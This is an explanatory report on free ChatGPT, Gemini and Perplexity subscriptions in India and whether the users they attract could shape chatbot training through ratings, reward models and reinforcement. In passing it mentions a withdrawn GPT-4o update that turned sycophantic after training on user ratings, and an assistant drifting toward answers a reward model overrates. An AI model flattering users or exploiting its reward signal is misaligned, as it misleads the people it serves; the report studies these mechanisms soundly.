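# Whose preferences shape chatbot training when companies give subscriptions away in particular countries

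## The free subscriptions and how chatbots learn from users

In the second half of 2025, three American companies began giving people in India free access to chatbot plans that normally cost money: OpenAI for ChatGPT, Google for Gemini, and Perplexity for its search engine, which answers questions in prose and cites web pages. By December 2025, India had more daily users of ChatGPT and of Gemini than any other country, according to market-research figures in Reuters' *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data*.

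Companies train later versions of their chatbots on some of their users' conversations and ratings, then release those versions to users everywhere. When a company gives away subscriptions in one country, the preferences of the users it gains there may therefore help shape the chatbot for everyone else. Whether this happens in practice is an open question, since no known public study has traced the whole path from a free plan to a changed model.

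### The Indian offers

The first giveaway was announced on 17 July 2025, when the telecom company Airtel (2025) said that all 360 million of its customers, including those who bought only home internet or satellite television, could claim twelve months of Perplexity Pro, which it valued at ₹17,000. In December Perplexity started asking these users for a card or another payment method to "protect the program for legitimate users", according to an email that Business Today (2025) quoted. From then on, a subscription would become a paid one after the free year unless the user cancelled. India TV (2026) reported that the offer closed to new users on 16 January 2026. Anyone who had already claimed it kept a full year from activation, so the last free years end in mid-January 2027. Rahul M (2026) reported in *Airtel Discontinues Free Perplexity Pro Offer Worth Rs 17,000* that Airtel now gives its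 customers a year of Adobe Express Premium, a design tool, instead.

Google's offer followed on 30 October 2025, through Reliance, the conglomerate behind India's largest mobile operator, Jio. In *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI*, Google vice presidents Woodward and Ben-Yair (2025) promised Jio customers 18 free months of the Google AI Pro plan, starting with those aged 18 to 25. The plan included higher limits on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, along with image and video generators and two terabytes of storage. Google valued the package at about ₹35,100, or $399 at the exchange rate in Business Recorder's *India's Reliance Jio users to get 18-month free access*.

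Fewer people qualify for this offer than the 500 million Jio customers that press reports often cite. Customers must hold an Unlimited 5G phone plan costing at least ₹349 and lose the benefit if they leave it, according to Business Today's *Reliance, Google partner to offer free Gemini Pro AI access* (2025). Reliance Industries wrote of reaching every Jio customer "in the shortest time possible" in its media release, *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India's AI Revolution* (2025). The 5G condition still applied a year later, at the end of October 2026, when the Hindi newspaper Pratahkal described the offer as open to customers over 18 on those plans. The earliest 18-month subscriptions expire around the end of April 2027.

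OpenAI gave away subscriptions in India without a telecom partner. It had launched ChatGPT Go there in August 2025 as its cheapest paid plan, at ₹399 a month (a little under $5), with ten times the message limits of the free version. It then made Go free for a year to everyone in India who signed up during a promotion starting on 4 November, the day of its first developer event in Bengaluru. A company statement that TelecomTalk reprinted called this a "limited-time promotional period" but gave no closing date. Business Today (2025) reported that new subscribers had to enter a credit card or an account on UPI, India's instant bank-payment system, and that people who already paid for Go through the website or Google Play had their next bill pushed back by twelve months. The Week's *ChatGPT Go 1-year free trial for Indian users comes with THIS catch* (2025) advised subscribers who didn't want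 to pay afterwards to switch off automatic renewal or cancel just before the year was up.

The first of those years ended on 4 November 2026. Each subscriber's year ends on its own date, after which the subscription costs ₹399 a month, according to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026). Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (2026) relayed a report that some accounts are offered three months at ₹99 a month, a total of ₹297 instead of ₹1,197, after completing a cancellation survey. It included advice to give price as the reason for leaving and Gemini as the alternative. OpenAI has not explained the discount, which could be an experiment, a promotion limited to India or an attempt to stop people from cancelling.

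People who cancel Go can keep using ChatGPT on the Free plan. By November 2026, both plans allowed unlimited everyday text chats, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, and Go's remaining advantages were in features such as image generation, file uploads and data analysis. So a student in Nagpur whose free year lapses can keep chatting and rating answers much as before. If the free year did change who uses ChatGPT, that change may well continue after the subsidy ends.

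Other giveaways are smaller, and some select people by occupation or by bank. Business Recorder noted that Google was already giving students in India a free year of AI Pro before the Jio deal. OpenAI gives verified military service members, veterans and retirees a year of ChatGPT Plus, the tier above Go. Perplexity gave a free year of Pro to customers of PayPal and of the American payment app Venmo, according to Washington and Lee University's *PayPal, Venmo Users Can Get Perplexity Pro, Comet Browser Access for Free* (2025). It also gave two free months to some customers of the banking app Revolut. Revolut's *Perplexity Pro 2 Months Free Trial* lists the United Kingdom and 30 other European countries, and limits the trial to Standard account holders who had agreed to receive marketing. All of these are subsidised plans, which are paid subscriptions that a company gives free or far below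 the usual price to people in one country or group. The Indian plans stand out because they combine a long free period with a very large eligible population.

### Why the companies do it

The companies publicly describe the free subscriptions as a way to expand access. Reuters reported that Pragya Misra, an OpenAI executive in India, called the free year part of a "continued India-first commitment" that would make the tools more accessible. Woodward and Ben-Yair wrote about expanding access to Google's models, and Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, used much the same language in Airtel's announcement.

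Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to give subscriptions away, and the Indian telecom industry has used this approach before. Reliance launched Jio in 2016 with months of free data and calls, and kept enough of the people this attracted to pass 500 million users. A habit formed in a free year is worth something even if only a minority ever pays. Mohammad Faisal A, an analyst at the research firm TechArc, told Outlook Business, for *AI Giants' India Push*, that if 10% or 20% of India's digital users eventually subscribed, the platforms would have hundreds of millions of paying customers. That estimate is generous, since India has just under a billion internet users and a tenth of them is about 100 million, but the strategy does not depend on the exact figure. Taking card details at the start also helps, because subscribers who forget to cancel begin paying.

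Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people who never pay. In late August 2026 it began showing ads in India to logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans, but not on the more expensive plans, according to IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026). Labelled ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI keeps them away from topics such as health and politics. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but cannot see anyone's chats. More than 50 brands were due to start in the first week, and small businesses would soon be able to buy their own ads with budgets from ₹725 a day. The same programme had started in the United States in February and passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. In India the ads began more than two months before the first free Go year ran out, so OpenAI could start earning from subscribers who had not yet paid.

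Five analysts told Reuters that the companies also want Indian conversations as training data. They may be right, but the offers are weak evidence for it, because getting people used to the chatbots, winning renewals and selling advertising would be reason enough to make them. The motive also matters less than it seems, because if user feedback shapes models, a country's users have the same influence whether companies recruited them for advertising revenue or for data.

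### From a text predictor to an assistant

Feedback could have that influence because of how companies build chatbots. Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no settled tendency to answer a question. In a later stage, called post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by using worked examples and rewards for good answers.

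Suppose a user writes, "My manager wants me to work this Sunday. Write a message saying I can't." A model trained only to predict text might continue with more complaints about the manager, as a forum thread would. To correct this, developers first collect examples of similar requests with good replies written by a person or another model. They then adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make replies like the examples more likely. This teaches the model to write the message but gives it little guidance on which of two decent messages is better.

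For that, developers have the model write several candidate responses to the same request. Suppose there are two:

- Draft A says in two sentences that the writer is not available on Sunday and will be back on Monday.
- Draft B opens with an apology, mentions a family commitment and offers to finish the work first thing on Monday.

A rater reads the two drafts and picks one. The request, the drafts and the choice make one item of preference data. The rater can only choose from what the model wrote, so if both drafts are in formal English, the choice cannot show that this user would have liked the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in Delhi would use with a manager.

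Nobody can rate every answer a chatbot will ever give. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on the preference data to predict how much people will like an answer. It reads a request and a reply and returns a single number. The usual recipe ties those numbers to choices through a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two drafts, the predicted chance that a rater prefers B is

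P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A))))

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as they can. If 70 out of 100 raters pick the apologetic draft, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero. The reward model also generalises from these choices. If it has learned that people like an apology in a message to a manager, it will probably score apologies highly in messages to landlords and professors, even though no rater saw those messages. A modest set of comparisons can therefore affect many answers, and the tastes of one group of raters can shape answers to people who do not share them.

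The last stage is reinforcement. The assistant writes fresh answers to a large number of requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and the low-scoring kinds less so. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with, so that what training maximises is roughly

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

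where β sets how strictly the penalty applies. Without some such brake the assistant tends to drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. After enough rounds it will, by default, apologise to the manager and offer Monday morning.

Companies vary this recipe. Some methods train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Much recent post-training also uses other reward signals (scores used to reinforce answers), such as a test that checks whether a program runs, a rule about format, or a grade from a second model. Users' tastes have little influence where a test can settle whether an answer is right, as in arithmetic, and much more on tasks like the message to the manager, which depends mostly on tone.

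One user's preferences can affect other users' answers only through training, not through a chatbot's memory. ChatGPT can remember that a user likes short messages and apply this in that user's later chats, but doing so doesn't change the model's parameters.

### Whose choices count as feedback

The rater who picked Draft B might be a hired worker or a user. Hired raters are typically contractors who work through requests a company has chosen and follow written guidelines about what makes an answer good. The company decides how many to hire and where. Users bring their own requests, follow no guidelines and rate an answer only when they feel like it. A free subscription in India can change who the users are, but it doesn't affect the hired workforce.

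Feedback from users can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down, or a choice between two answers shown side by side. A company can turn these ratings into preference data or use them as a separate reward signal in training, as OpenAI did in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Implicit feedback is what a user's behaviour reveals about an answer. For example, someone who receives a draft and types "make it more polite" has shown a preference for a politer version. Implicit feedback is much more common, since every conversation produces some, but it is harder to interpret because a user who leaves after one answer may have been delighted with it or may have given up.

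Model specifications and A/B tests also limit what feedback can do. A model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is a company's written rules for how its model should behave. Developers can train towards those rules directly by having people or other models grade answers against them. An A/B test comes at the end. Some users get a new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares their reactions before deciding whether to release the new version.

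### How a subsidy could change a model

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose 40 in 100 of a chatbot's existing raters prefer the apologetic draft, so the reward model scores the blunt one about 0.41 higher. A free plan then brings in people of whom 70 in 100 prefer the apologetic draft. If these newcomers supply half of all the comparisons, the apologetic draft wins 55 times in 100, and the reward model scores it 0.20 higher than the blunt one. Reinforcement then pushes the assistant toward more deferential messages to managers, even though nobody at the company decided to make that change.

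Several conditions must all hold for anything like this invented example to happen in reality.

1. The offer has to change the user mix, the shares of users who come from each country, age group and language. A student who would have used the ordinary free version just as much adds nothing new.
2. The company has to be allowed to use the newcomers' conversations and ratings, and has to select them. What it may use and does select is the feedback pool. OpenAI's own description of Go says that it may use conversations to improve its models and that users can opt out.
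3. The newcomers have to give feedback that the company can read. Fifty million people who never press a button count for little in a pool built from button presses.
4. Their preferences have to differ from those of the people already in the pool, and on the same sort of request. If users in Pune and Ohio pick the same draft, it makes no difference which of them the company asks.
5. Training has to let the difference through. Hired raters, the model specification and other reward signals can all outweigh users. A company can also cancel the effect on purpose by reweighting, which means counting some people's feedback more or less so that the pool matches a chosen population.
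6. The released model has to behave differently, and for people outside the subsidised country too. A model might learn to apologise to managers only when the request is in Hindi or mentions an Indian workplace, in which case users in Ohio would never notice. The change also has to survive the A/B test, although the people in that test are users as well, and the same free plan may have altered who they are.

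## Four views of what the free plans do to the models

People who write about the free plans, or about how chatbots learn from users, disagree over which of these conditions hold. Some analysts think the companies are buying training data and that Indian users will shape the models. Others think the plans are a commercial bet and that the company still decides how its model behaves. Digital-rights writers object that users hand over data and get no say in return. Researchers who build preference datasets also want feedback from more countries, but they choose whom to ask. Many of these people hold more than one of the views, and several have never written about India's free plans.

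### The free plans buy training data

The five analysts Reuters interviewed in December 2025 argued that Indian conversations provide material mostly missing from existing training data, above all the mixing of languages and dialects. Sagar Vishnoi, co-founder of the think tank Future Shift Labs, said current datasets "lack information on user behaviour patterns in the region" and that free plans fill the gap.

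Someone in Delhi might type "Boss ko message likh do ki Sunday ko nahi aa paunga" ("Write a message to the boss saying I can't come in on Sunday"). Books and newspapers contain plenty of formal Hindi and English but much less writing like this. Chat logs also record whether the person accepts the draft, asks for it in English or explains the request again. A company that trains on such exchanges can learn how people phrase requests and which answers satisfy them.

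Payal Arora, a professor of inclusive AI cultures at Utrecht University, made a broader claim to Rest of World, a publication about technology outside the West. She argued that models trained on Indian data have to handle many languages and messy input, so "What works in India will scale better everywhere else." India is the only market of its size open to most Silicon Valley firms, because China is closed to them. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, India is "the largest real-world training environment for generative AI".

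The plans can also generate more data from people who already used the ordinary free versions. Anees Hassan, a PhD student in Hyderabad, told Reuters that he used to hit the message limits quickly. He now spends three hours a day on the free ChatGPT and Gemini plans, finding citations and refining his writing. But he has opted out of sharing his data for training, so his extra hours probably add nothing to the feedback pool.

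This argument is mostly about ability. A model that learns to read Delhi's mixture of Hindi and English becomes more useful in Delhi, but a user in Ohio may never notice. For Indian users to shape the model for everyone, their conversations would also have to teach it which tone, length or opinion people prefer, and it would have to apply those lessons in other languages. The analysts quoted in these articles don't describe that step. It is plausible because reward models generalise, but the value of Indian language data doesn't show that it happens.

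OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) predicted that young Indian users would play "an outsized role in shaping the future of AI", which sounds like support for this view. The passage is about who adopts the technology and what they do with it, and does not mention training.

### The company decides how the model behaves

The commercial part of this view starts from how little Indian users were paying. People in India downloaded the ChatGPT app more than 29 million times in the 90 days before August 2025 but spent only about $3.6 million on in-app purchases, according to Appfigures data in Outlook Respawn. That is about 12 cents per download, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to pursue renewals and advertising. The stock-market listing that IANS reported it was planning in August 2026 added to that reason.

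Perplexity had a different problem because it makes no phones and its name was less familiar. In The Secretariat's *Airtel Is Giving Free Perplexity AI*, technology policy specialist Mohit Chawdhry called the Airtel deal "the easiest way to get on millions of devices in India". Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the digital-policy publication MediaNama, told Rest of World that the deal would help Perplexity keep competing and raise more money, and noted that its valuation had risen after the Indian launch. Perplexity has made similar offers through SoftBank in Japan and SK Telecom in South Korea, and to owners of Samsung Galaxy phones in the United States. A search for new languages cannot explain the American offer, since training data already includes plenty of American English.

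The technical part of the view comes from OpenAI's descriptions of its own work. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the qualities the company tries to reward in answers: being correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. OpenAI chooses the reward signals and how much each one counts. Before a release, staff run automated tests, try the model by hand and check its safety, then run a small A/B test. User ratings can therefore influence a model both in training, as one reward signal among several, and in the A/B test, as part of the evidence.

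The weight given to each part of the reward matters a great deal. In the invented example of the message to the manager, the reward model scored the apologetic draft 0.20 higher than the blunt one after the new users arrived. If that score made up only a tenth of the total reward, the lead would shrink to 0.02, and a mild preference for brevity in the other nine tenths would be enough to keep the blunt draft ahead. OpenAI has not disclosed its actual weights in these accounts.

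Written rules give the company a second means of control. Any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI considers public feedback, but the company decides whether to change a rule. Neither of these OpenAI posts discusses free subscriptions. Applied to India, they imply that tens of millions of new users would change the model's behavior only as far as the company allowed.

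That control has limits, some of which OpenAI acknowledges. Its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and training sometimes teaches behaviour that nobody intended, as it did in the withdrawn GPT-4o update, to which user ratings probably contributed. The Model Spec also lets the model adjust its tone and style to suit a user without being told to, but allows it to depart from truthfulness or objectivity only on explicit instruction. Both drafts to the manager would probably comply. User ratings therefore have the most room to influence tone and style, on which people in different countries might well disagree.

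Users can also influence the rules. OpenAI wrote that the Model Spec had changed substantially since 2024, partly because the company had learned more about what users prefer and need. If people in India become a large share of its users, the company may learn different things, although its staff would still have to write any new rules.

### Users supply data without gaining a say

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, examined what ChatGPT's feedback buttons allow people to express. They surveyed 526 users in May 2023 and then analysed the design of the buttons. 76% had given a thumbs up or down and 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, but only 29% had written a comment. Commenters mostly wanted to contribute to AI development or to report on how well the chatbot handled their task. Social or ethical concerns came last among the listed motives.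 Only 11% of commenters had heard back from OpenAI.

With the buttons, people also have to use the chatbot before rating it, cannot revise a rating later, and rate without hearing what anyone else thinks. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it also ran a competition for free-form reports of risks and harms, with prizes of $500 in credits. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the company moved from these reports towards simple ratings because the ratings were easy to process in training.

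A woman in Pune can use the buttons to choose the apologetic draft, but not to argue that a chatbot shouldn't encourage employees to apologise for taking a Sunday off, or that OpenAI should work on its Marathi before adding another image tool. Cooper and Zafiroglu say that recruiting more people, or more varied people, to press the same buttons "misses the core issue". They want companies to discuss the purpose of the models with groups and institutions that they affect, for instance through workshops in education, healthcare and journalism. They wrote before the Indian giveaways, but their argument implies that millions of extra users would provide more ratings without gaining any more say over the models.

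The survey is a poor guide to Indian users. The researchers recruited through their own social media accounts, AI forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. More than half the respondents lived in Europe outside the United Kingdom, and only about one in eight lived outside Europe, Africa and Oceania. The respondents were also early adopters, and 41% had used AI or data-science tools before ChatGPT. The argument about the buttons is more reliable than the percentages because it depends mainly on how the interface works.

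Indian writers have made a related complaint about the free plans. In *"Free AI" for data* (2025), The Leaflet called the Airtel offer a "quid-pro-quo" that "turns users into data sources", and asked whether people were knowingly agreeing to it. In *The Hidden Cost of Free AI*, CyberPeace proposed that companies obtain explicit consent before training on anyone's data, and that the government make them state how long an offer lasts, how it renews and how they use the data. Ankush Sabharwal, founder of the Indian AI company CoRover.ai, argued in Analytics India Magazine's *The Heavy Price of Free AI in India* that foreign firms should build in India and not treat it merely as a market or a source of data, an outcome in which his company has an obvious interest.

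India has rejected a free offer from an American technology company before. In 2015 Facebook launched Free Basics, which gave people free access to a limited set of internet services. Activists objected that Facebook was making itself a gatekeeper and collecting users' data, and one group called the scheme a new form of digital colonialism, according to Rest of World. India's telecom regulator banned Free Basics less than a year later for breaking net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all online services alike. The AI plans don't limit which websites people can visit, but Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told Analytics India Magazine that bundling Gemini with Jio and Perplexity with Airtel amounts to quiet commercial gatekeeping.

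The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, sees the same pattern in many poorer countries. In an interview in *Data Rich*, published before India's AI summit in February 2026, Hao (2026) quoted the leaders of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand: "Now they're taking our data and trying to sell it back to us". Hao doesn't mention the Indian plans, but the quotation fairly well describes a free year that renews at ₹399 a month. She wants countries to build small, specialised models under local control. Te Hiku did this with a speech-recognition tool for the Māori language, and refused to give the underlying data to large technology companies.

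These writers make two different complaints, that people don't know what they are giving away and that the company is free to decide what to do with the data. Explicit consent would address only the first. Neither complaint implies that ratings have no effect on the model. Cooper and Zafiroglu worry that the buttons give too much influence to frequent users and people with AI experience. Indian ratings could change the model's style even if the people who gave them had no part in any decision about it.

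### Preferences from more countries, gathered deliberately

The PRISM, Community Alignment and PLURAL datasets contain preferences deliberately collected from people in several countries. A researcher who recruits raters can decide how many people to ask in each country, give them comparable questions and record who they are. A company that relies on whoever signed up for a promotion leaves much of this to its marketing department and a telecom partner. The methods used to build the three datasets imply that free plans are a poor way to find out what people around the world want from a chatbot, though the researchers who built them have not made that argument about subsidies.

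The invented example shows what difference the choice makes. The apologetic draft, which 40 in 100 existing users and 70 in 100 newcomers preferred, won there because the newcomers supplied half the comparisons. Now suppose the newcomers are all Indian, the existing users all live elsewhere, and the company weights each group by its share of the world's population. India has about 18%, so the result is

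0.18 × 70 + 0.82 × 40 = 45.4

and the blunt draft wins. Nobody's preference has changed. In the unweighted pool, the length of a promotion and the number of people who claimed it would have decided the outcome. Weighting by population is itself a choice, of course, and a company that counted every country equally or followed its current user numbers would get a different answer.

Weighting by country also can't correct for which Indians signed up. OpenAI says people aged 18 to 34 send about 80% of ChatGPT messages in India, and Google's offer requires an Unlimited 5G phone plan. A 60-year-old farmer in Bihar is unlikely to have much influence on a pool of these users, however heavily a company weights India.

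OpenAI has tried deliberate recruitment on a small scale, enlisting about 1,000 people in 19 countries for *Collective alignment* (2025). Each participant ranked four candidate responses to each of 5 to 20 requests on contested subjects and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same responses by how well they followed the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political speech, sexual or graphic content and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI's staff turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

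About a third of the sample lived in the United States, and everyone had to read English, which excluded people who read only Hindi or Tamil. The analysts in Reuters would presumably count those languages among the most valuable. A thousand recruits also cannot cover the range of what tens of millions of people ask in a day. One compromise would be to use the recruits to estimate what a population prefers and then adjust the much larger feedback pool to match.

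Cooper and Zafiroglu would still object. They had already criticised OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier experiments with public input, in which participants "remain as consumers rather than co-creators". OpenAI's later exercise is open to the same criticism, since the company chose the requests, wrote or generated the answers and made the final decisions. Better sampling makes the raters more like the public without giving the public control of the company.

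### Where the views fit together and where they part

The commercial and data explanations are easy to combine. Tarun Pathak of Counterpoint Research said in the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians* that the plan was to get Indians hooked before asking them to pay, and that "The more unique, first-hand data they gather, the better their models". Gogia similarly told Analytics India Magazine that the offers were meant to shape habits, train models and secure market dominance. A company could also train heavily on Indian conversations to improve its model's Hindi while using written rules to keep the model's opinions the same.

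The views conflict over whether the company controls how newcomers' ratings influence the model. If those ratings change the model's behaviour for everyone without the company intending it, the company has less control than its own account suggests. If the company filters the ratings out or gives them little weight, Indian users may improve the model's command of their languages without affecting its behaviour elsewhere. Deliberate sampling matters in both cases, to correct a lopsided pool of ratings in the first and to collect preferences the company would otherwise ignore in the second.

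The table lists the predictions each view suggests on six factual questions. Most are inferences, because few people who hold these views have made forecasts this specific.

| Question | The plans buy training data | The company decides | Users supply data without a say | Preferences need deliberate sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the free plans change who uses the chatbots? | Yes, and the newcomers write in ways that existing data lacks | Yes, but the gain to the company is mainly renewals and advertising | Yes, and many people became dependent on foreign firms | Yes, but the newcomers are a skewed sample of India |
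| Do companies train on the newcomers' conversations? | Yes, and they especially want mixed-language ones | Only on those the company selects | Yes, often without users' informed consent | Perhaps, without enough correction for who signed up |
| Who gives feedback? | Enough newcomers to matter, if only by rephrasing requests | It matters little, since ratings are one signal among many | Mostly frequent and technically confident users | A minority who differ from other users |
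| Do preferences differ by country? | Yes in language and use, less clearly in taste | Perhaps, mostly on tone and style | Yes, but the buttons miss many of the differences that matter | Yes, and people within a country differ too |
| Does training pass those differences on? | Yes | Only as far as the chosen weights and rules allow | Only where they suit the company's aims | Yes, in proportions that nobody chose, unless the company reweights |
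| Has model behaviour moved for users elsewhere? | Yes, at least in handling varied language | Not much, unless the company changed its rules or signals | Possibly in style, but not in what the model is for | Possibly, towards India's heaviest users more than towards India |

All four views are compatible with a surge of Indian users, so user numbers alone are weak evidence for choosing between them. A better test would be whether ChatGPT's drafts for people in Ohio became more deferential after the raters changed, while the written rules and the weights stayed the same. If they did, that would be strong evidence against the view that the company decides. The complaint that users have no say is harder to test this way, because a model could write exactly as people in Pune prefer while OpenAI alone still decided what to build and whom to charge. Evidence against that complaint would have to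 show that users' objections changed such a decision.

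## How far the free plans changed who uses the chatbots

Use of all three chatbots in India rose steeply in 2025, but the free plans probably explain only part of the rise. The evidence for a large effect is strongest for Perplexity. ChatGPT was already growing very fast before OpenAI gave subscriptions away, and Gemini's gain in the first weeks of its offer was modest.

### The December 2025 figures

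The most detailed public figures come from Sensor Tower, a market-research firm that estimates app use. It told Reuters that in early December 2025 ChatGPT had 73 million daily users in India, 607% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as in the United States. Gemini had 17 million, compared with 3 million in the United States, and had grown by 15% since the Jio offer began. India's share of Perplexity's daily users worldwide had risen from 7% to more than a third within a year.

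The early data don't establish that OpenAI's free plan caused a jump in ChatGPT use, although Reuters took them to suggest that the free plans caused one. ChatGPT's daily users in India rose 607% in a year, from about 10 million to about 73 million, but the offer was only about five weeks old by the end of that period. At a constant percentage growth rate, ChatGPT would have reached about 60 million daily users before the offer started and added the last 12 or 13 million without it. A count from early November would show whether growth sped up after the offer began, but Reuters did not give one.

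Gemini's 15% rise in daily users is a closer before-and-after comparison because it is measured from the start of the offer. It implies an increase of about 2.2 million daily users, from about 14.8 million to 17 million. Growth at ChatGPT's average pace that year would have been about 25% over the same six weeks or so. Google first opened its offer to 18- to 25-year-olds, so the 15% may understate the later effect of the full offer. It also excludes any extra use by people who already used Gemini daily and now had higher limits.

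Perplexity's figures allow a rough comparison with other countries. For every 100 daily users elsewhere, Perplexity had between 7 and 8 in India at the start of the period and at least 50 at the end, so the ratio rose at least sixfold. A better product or more publicity worldwide would have raised the number of users both in India and elsewhere, so it can't explain this rise. The obvious explanation is Airtel's offer of a free year to its 360 million customers, which had been running for five months by the end of the period, though part of the change may have come before the offer began in July.

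### Separating the offers from other growth

To measure what an offer did, an analyst has to estimate how many users the chatbot would have had without it. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, borrows the growth rate from similar countries that had no offer. If that rate is g, then

effect of the offer = users after − users before × (1 + g)

If Gemini's daily users in comparable countries grew by 10% over the same weeks, India would have reached 16.3 million without the offer, and the remaining 0.7 million could be attributed to it. If they grew by 20%, India's growth would have been slightly lower than theirs, and the offer would seem to have had no effect. Reuters published no growth rate for comparable countries, so the Jio deal could account for many of Gemini's 2.2 million extra users or none of them.

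Choosing the comparison countries is the hard part, because the method works only if India's user base would have grown at the same rate as theirs without the offer. Indonesia and Bangladesh are plausible choices, since many people there also go online mainly by phone, but that similarity does not guarantee equal growth. ChatGPT's Indian user base was multiplying long before the offer, and growth had differed between countries for years. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), weekly users had increased fastest in relative terms since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, a measure of income, education and life expectancy. An analyst who compared India with the United States would therefore credit the free plan with growth that poorer countries were having anyway. Asia's total would not work as a comparison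 either, because India makes up a large part of it.

The offers also overlapped. OpenAI started its giveaway five days after Google announced the Jio deal, while Airtel customers were still claiming free Perplexity subscriptions. A comparison of ChatGPT use in India and Indonesia would therefore combine the effect of OpenAI's offer with any loss of users to the two rival offers.

OpenAI's country rankings weakly suggest that the effect on ChatGPT use was not dramatic. The company ranks countries by messages sent per person, and its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists the ten that climbed furthest between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The Dominican Republic and Haiti each rose nine places and Japan rose eight. India was not on the list, even though Austria made it by rising only four places. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that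 Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in the second quarter. Reuters had reported in December that the free year of Go was available only in India, so several countries without the offer climbed further than India did with it. But the offer had already run for eight weeks of the last quarter of 2025, so any jump in November would have raised India's starting position. A country can also send many more messages without overtaking the one above it.

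The companies could measure the change in who uses their chatbots much better with their own records. During the first weeks of the Jio offer, Google could have compared 25-year-olds, who qualified, with 26-year-olds, who did not qualify but are otherwise nearly identical. Perplexity could compare Airtel's customers with Jio's. OpenAI has no such comparison group because it made Go free to everyone in India who signed up, but it knows which subscribers already had accounts and how much they used them. No public analysis of this kind seems to exist for any of the three companies.

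### India's share of ChatGPT's users in 2026

OpenAI counts weekly users, and its figures are hard to reconcile with Sensor Tower's. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ranked India second to the United States, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* (2026). Two months earlier, Sensor Tower had put India far ahead by daily users. India was still OpenAI's second-largest market in late June, when Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director*, reported Prabhjeet Singh's appointment to run the Indian business. By early November both Singh and Altman were saying that India had overtaken the United States, though Altman gave no numbers in the podcast interview described by Ríos (2026) in *Sam Altman afirmó que India ya tiene más usuarios de ChatGPT*.

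India could have had twice as many daily ChatGPT users as the United States but fewer weekly users only if Indians opened it on far more days each week than Americans. That is possible, but the two counts may cover different things. For example, Sensor Tower may capture phone apps better than browsers on office computers, which probably matter more in the United States.

India's share of weekly users is easier to estimate. OpenAI (2026) announced in February that more than 100 million people in India used ChatGPT each week, out of a worldwide total it put at over 800 million. That made India roughly one user in eight. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reported that Singh said in November that the Indian audience had doubled since January, but noted that the number of users can't be calculated from this because Singh gave no January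 figure. The worldwide total had by then reached 1.2 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

The change in India's share can be calculated without the missing headcount. The number of users in India doubled while the number worldwide grew by at most half, so India's share must have risen by at least a third, to perhaps one user in six. India has about 18% of the world's people, so it is not over-represented among ChatGPT's users even though it is the largest market.

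A rough calculation shows how much of this the free plan could have caused. Suppose India's weekly users rose from 100 million in January to 200 million in November. That would mean users elsewhere grew from about 700 million to 1 billion, or 43%. At that rate India would have reached 143 million, which is 57 million fewer. Those 57 million are a little under 5% of ChatGPT's users worldwide, and the offer probably brought in only some of them, because ChatGPT was also growing fast in other developing countries. The estimate leaves out people who joined because of the offer in November and December 2025, so the full effect could be larger.

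In the invented example of the message to the manager, the newcomers supplied half of all comparisons, enough to make the apologetic draft win. If they supplied 5%, with the same tastes, the apologetic draft would win only 41.5 times in 100 and the blunt draft would stay ahead. The newcomers could still have more influence than this if they rate answers unusually often, or if they rate kinds of requests that existing users rarely rate.

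### Who was using ChatGPT when the offer began

OpenAI launched its Signals programme of usage data in February 2026 with *How India uses ChatGPT*, the fullest public description of ChatGPT's Indian users. The report's charts end in November 2025, the month the free year began, so it describes people who used ChatGPT before the offer and is most useful as a baseline.

| | India | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
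| Messages from people aged 18 to 24 | Just under half | About a third |
| Typically feminine names | A little over 40% of users | A little over half of messages |
| Messages about work | About 35% | About 30% |

OpenAI described the large share of young people as broadly consistent with India's population, 40% of which is under 25. But that 40% includes children, and OpenAI's data excludes everyone under 18. People aged 18 to 24 are therefore far more over-represented among ChatGPT's adult users than the comparison suggests. The free plan did not cause this, since this age group had already overtaken people aged 25 to 34 in mid-2024 as the group sending the most messages.

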